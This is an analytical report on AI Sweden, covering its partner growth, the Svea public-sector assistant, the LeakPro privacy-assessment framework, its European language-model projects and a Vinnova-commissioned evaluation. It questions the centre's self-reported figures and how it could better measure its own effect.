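AI Sweden has grown from a mainly west Swedish initiative with about 40 partners into a national network of more than 180. There is good evidence that many partners value the centre and work together through it. It is much less clear how far the centre has increased the use of AI in Sweden, because most published figures come from partners and users judging their own progress.

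### How fast has the partnership grown?

| Date | Partners |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | more than 40 |
| January 2020 | nearly 70 |
| 2023 | more than 120 |
| End of 2024 | more than 140 |
| March 2025 | more than 150 |
| August 2025 | more than 160 |
| December 2025 | more than 170 |
| September 2026 | more than 180 |

The August 2025 figure comes from the European AI Forum (2025), a Brussels-based network that AI Sweden had just joined. The December figure comes from AI Sweden's *Afa Försäkring and the Swedish Agency for Marine and Water Management join* (2025). The latest comes from TechSverige (2026), the tech industry's organisation, which became a partner that month.

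AI Sweden reported that the network grew by 30 percent in 2025, but the totals show slower growth. They rose from "more than 140" to "more than 170", an increase of about 21 percent. Even if those figures meant 141 and 179, growth would have been 27 percent. AI Sweden also said that the network had already passed 150 going into 2025, and an increase from 150 to 170 is only about 13 percent.

AI Sweden may have counted new partners without subtracting those that left. It announced 49 new partners in January, March, August and the last three months of 2025, and more joined in May and June, though some of the 19 announced in January had probably signed up in 2024. Growth of 30 percent would mean 42 to 45 new partners, which fits these announcements well.

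If this explanation is right, some partners left during the year. The figures for 2024 also suggest departures. AI Sweden had more than 120 partners in 2023 and added 41 in 2024, which would make over 160, but it counted fewer than that at the end of 2024. The centre announces new partners by name but has not said how many have left. That number would help show whether partners find membership worth the fee.

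The mix of partners has changed too. Four of the nine organisations that planned the centre were vehicle companies, while many recent partners are public bodies. The eight that joined in March 2025 included the Swedish Armed Forces, the Defence Research Agency and the Defence Materiel Administration, according to AI Sweden (2025). Four of the six new partners listed in AI Sweden's *Partner network expands with six new members* (2026) were also public bodies: two municipalities, the Radiation Safety Authority and the National Board of Forensic Medicine.

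### Svea, a shared assistant for the public sector

Svea is a chatbot that public employees can use to summarise long documents, edit texts or draft reports. AI Sweden developed the first prototype in 2024 with three municipalities, three regions and the chipmaker Intel. When an employee asks a question, Svea can search the organisation's documents for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. The system runs on computers in Sweden and does not depend on a particular model, according to AI Sweden's *A shared digital assistant for the public sector*.

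The participating bodies do much of the work themselves. Their lawyers help establish what the rules allow, and their employees produce training data by rating combinations of questions and answers. About 700 employees have contributed more than 500,000 data points. This data is particularly useful because confidentiality rules prevent the developers from reading users' chats.

Svea had more than 15,000 registered users in 2025, according to AI Sweden's annual report. In September of that year, AI Sweden (2025) counted 1,500 weekly users, about a tenth as many.

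In April 2025, about 80 percent of those using the prototype said it saved them time, according to AI Sweden. By the time of the annual report, nine in ten active users said it both saved time and improved the quality of their work. They reported saving an average of about 1.9 hours a week, or more than two working weeks a year.

AI Sweden used these answers to estimate an efficiency gain of SEK 50 million a year, but did not publish the number of users in the calculation or the value it placed on an hour. If 1,500 people each save 1.9 hours a week for 45 weeks a year, they save about 128,000 hours, and SEK 50 million works out to about SEK 390 an hour. That is a reasonable cost for an hour of a public employee's time, so the estimate probably covers roughly 1,500 users. If it covered all 15,000, an hour would be worth only SEK 39.

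AI Sweden mentioned no comparison group, so the estimate depends on how well users can judge how long a task would have taken without Svea. Employees who found the chatbot useless have probably stopped using it, so their experience does not lower the average. The savings may still be real, but 1.9 hours is probably too high for a typical employee who tries Svea.

The SEK 50 million is also an estimate of what the time saved is worth, so it does not give a municipality that much more to spend. An employee who finishes a report early may use the extra hour to see a client, which could be very worthwhile but does not reduce the wage bill. The calculation does not appear to subtract the cost of computing, training and the hours employees spend rating data.

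AI Sweden could have run a better test by timing common tasks done by staff at the organisations joining in 2026, before they got access. These organisations had also volunteered for the project, so they would have been a fairer comparison than public bodies with no interest in it.

The project's members judged that the second phase, which ended in December 2025, had largely met its objective. In Vinnova's *A common digital assistant for the Swedish public sector*, they reported 2,500 hours of training for more than 500 people, about five hours each. Jonatan Permert, who manages the project, said in AI Sweden's *Lessons learned from Svea* (2025) that users were often beginners with generative AI and that the technology was not the biggest obstacle. He thought the public sector needed broad training and leaders who encouraged staff to use AI. Many public employees also work away from a desk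 and rely on a phone, which limits what a chatbot designed for office tasks can do for them.

Permert was concerned that many public bodies with similar needs were each developing their own chatbots and transcription tools. He argued that 600 organisations could not sustainably build 600 sets of tools. This is a good argument for a shared service, but not necessarily for Svea. The Swedish Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency have planned another shared effort, the "AI workshop", which is funded in the 2026 budget. It is to include legal guidance and a secure test environment, according to Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden*. The two services could complement each other, but they could also duplicate work, which both were meant to reduce.

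Svea is still a prototype. In its third phase, AI Sweden and the participants aimed to make it more stable, test how it could handle sensitive information and find a long-term way to run and fund it, according to Vinnova's *Phase 3*. Vinnova's grant for this phase was due to end in October 2026. No headline on AI Sweden's news page up to 9 November announced a permanent service. Without one, the participants will keep the skills and training data they have gained but could lose the time savings.

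### LeakPro and the privacy of training data

A model trained on patient records may retain information about the patients. In an earlier pilot project, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection found that it was not feasible to assess how likely a model was to leak such information. AI Sweden explained that organisations therefore had to treat these models as personal data. This makes it hard for hospitals to share models with each other, even if the actual risk of a leak is very small.

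LeakPro is an open-source framework that organisations can use to measure that risk before sharing a model. It also covers synthetic data, which imitates real records, and federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. AI Sweden developed it from late 2023 to late 2025 with the research institute RISE, the technology companies Scaleout and Syndata, AstraZeneca, Sahlgrenska University Hospital and Region Halland, according to AI Sweden's *LeakPro*. The privacy authority took part in a reference group of legal experts.

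If LeakPro finds little leakage, that is evidence that a model is safe to share, but a test nobody has thought of yet might find more. Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Magnus Kjellberg, who heads the AI centre at Sahlgrenska and represents the region on AI Sweden's steering committee, said this required some legal consensus on how to assess AI risks.

Scaleout has built parts of LeakPro into what it sells. Syndata uses LeakPro in two projects, and participants in two other Vinnova-funded projects also use it. AI Sweden also reported that the results had informed decisions on whether to release trained models openly. The project's own summary in Vinnova's *LEAKPRO* adds that Syndata used the framework in collaboration with the privacy authority. This is more uptake than many research projects achieve. However, the named users helped to build the tool, so their use of it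 is weak evidence of its appeal to others.

LeakPro may get a more independent test under an October 2026 agreement with Genomics England, a company owned by the British health department. AI Sweden says the agreement will let it try the tool on privacy risks in a major genomics library.

The first version of LeakPro did not cover generative models, which the developers considered possible to evaluate but too complex to include. This became a serious gap as organisations began to train large language models on medical and financial records. A second project, LeakPro 2, is adding such models. Its manager, Fazeleh Hoseini, also wants to measure how much harm a leak could do, since the probability of a leak does not show whether one record or a whole database is at risk. AI Sweden's *LeakPro 2 expands successful AI privacy assessment tool* (2026) describes plans to connect these measurements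 to the data protection assessments that organisations already carry out.

### From GPT-SW3 to European language models

GPT-SW3 was AI Sweden's first large language model and, according to AI Sweden, the first for the Nordic languages. Its lasting value is probably the experience the language team gained from building it, which helped AI Sweden join larger European projects.

These include TrustLLM, which focuses on Germanic languages, and EuroLingua-GPT, a project with the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS to train a model on 45 languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates the largest, OpenEuroLLM, and the Finnish company Silo GenAI co-leads it. AI Sweden says its language team plays a leading role.

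OpenEuroLLM has access to four of Europe's most powerful supercomputers. It has at least 10 million hours of processor time, equivalent to running about 1,140 graphics processors continuously for a year. A Swedish centre would have struggled to obtain this alone. But in its account of 2025, AI Sweden said the models' benefits would follow if the project succeeded.

The main argument for the project is control. Nina Ökvist, who leads AI Sweden's language team, accepted that public bodies and companies could sometimes use commercial models, but argued that they would often need open and transparent ones. An agency can find out what data went into an open model and run it on computers it chooses. It is unclear how many agencies will do so. According to AI Sweden's report for 2024, partners and others downloaded the centre's 37 open models 716,000 times, but some of those downloads may not have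 led to any use.

AI Sweden is also no longer the obvious organisation to develop a Swedish language model. In February 2026, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation started a project to train high-quality Swedish models on the Berzelius supercomputer in Linköping. WASP, a large research programme that the foundation finances, is working on it with NAISS, the national organisation for academic supercomputing. According to NAISS (2026), publishers, news media and authors are directly involved and keep the copyright to their texts. Their involvement could give the models better Swedish data than is freely available online. The project also blurs the original division of labour between WASP and AI Sweden.

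### What did the evaluation find?

Vinnova commissioned Ramboll to evaluate AI Sweden's work from 2019 to the end of 2024. Katarina Steijer, Sara Sandberg and Clara Leandersson of Ramboll wrote the 59-page report with Stefan Byttner of Halmstad University, and Vinnova published it in March 2026. The evaluators examined the centre's relevance, organisation and results, and how far it had met its objective. Vinnova's summary lists their main conclusions but does not describe their methods or give the size of any effect.

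The evaluators were outside AI Sweden but had some connection to it. Vinnova was assessing its own investment, and Halmstad University belonged to the core team of Information-driven healthcare, a project that AI Sweden ran with Vinnova's money, according to AI Sweden's report at the end of the project. This does not show that Byttner worked on the project or that either connection affected the conclusions. The evaluation also contains criticism, which suggests that its purpose was not to praise the centre.

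Three of the findings are favourable. AI Sweden has a strong position, and others see it as a legitimate organisation that can bring people together. It has contributed to new collaborations in which partners develop projects, knowledge and infrastructure. Larger companies and the public sector particularly benefit from the expertise and networks.

This is roughly what Vinnova wanted in 2018, when it complained of scattered initiatives and a fragmented municipal sector. Svea shows what a trusted organiser can do, since 55 public bodies would have struggled to agree on a shared assistant by themselves. The summary does not list small companies among those that benefit most. A large manufacturer probably has specialists who can use what they learn from other partners, while a small firm may first need someone to do the work.

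The other two findings, on partners' diverse needs and the centre's complex scope and funding, are the main published criticism of AI Sweden. The evaluators concluded that this complexity affects how clearly the centre's activities lead to results at partner organisations.

The summary does not explain how this happens, but one possible reason is that much of the centre's funding is tied to particular projects or regions. A partner whose needs match a current grant may get a great deal of help, while another may get little beyond events and contacts. It is also hard to tell whether a partner that improves does so because of its membership, a separate project or work it would have done anyway.

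AI Sweden had recognised part of the problem before the evaluation appeared. Martin Svensson, then its managing director, told the Swedish Chamber of Commerce that the centre was moving from general support for all sectors towards healthcare, municipalities and energy. Hospitals and energy companies could then get help with their specific problems, but partners in other industries may get less for the same fee. The evaluation stops at the end of 2024, which is too early to judge the new approach.

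Neither AI Sweden nor Vinnova appears to have published a detailed reply to the criticism. Vinnova presented the report as offering lessons on organising national AI initiatives and did not announce any changes to the centre.

### Did partners improve because of AI Sweden?

AI Sweden reports that in its annual survey for 2024, 86 percent of partners had increased their AI readiness and 90 percent worked with other partners in at least one project or initiative. The collaboration figure supports the evaluators' view that the centre creates collaborations. The readiness figure is compatible with their doubts about the centre's effects on partners, because a partner can become better prepared for AI without AI Sweden being the main reason.

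Organisations everywhere were taking up AI at the time, as generative models became better and easier to use. AI Sweden's own mapping in 2024 found that nine out of ten of Sweden's 290 municipalities, or about 260, were working with AI, which is far more than the centre's entire partnership. Many municipalities that had never paid a fee would presumably have reported greater readiness too. Organisations that join AI Sweden are also likely to be already planning to invest in AI. AI Sweden did not give the survey's response rate alongside the results, so it is unclear how well the answers represent all partners.

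The evaluation's published findings describe the centre's reputation, the collaborations it has contributed to and the benefits that partners experience. These findings are not enough to estimate the centre's effect either, because that would also require knowing what similar organisations achieved without the centre.

Even a comparison with non-partners could understate AI Sweden's effect, because it tries to help them as well. From 2022 it ran a national programme for municipalities and civil society with Vinnova, the association of municipalities and regions, and other public bodies. Rebecka Lönnroth of AI Sweden said the programme had shown that a national effort could deepen understanding and capability. If she is right, some of the progress outside the partnership is also due to AI Sweden.

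AI Sweden has measured the AI maturity of partner organisations since 2021. It could use this data to compare partners' progress before and after they joined, or to compare new partners with those that had been members for several years. This would be more informative than asking partners whether they had improved, though it would not account for every difference between them. The centre updated the assessment in September 2026 to reflect developments in AI, so new scores may be harder to compare with old ones.
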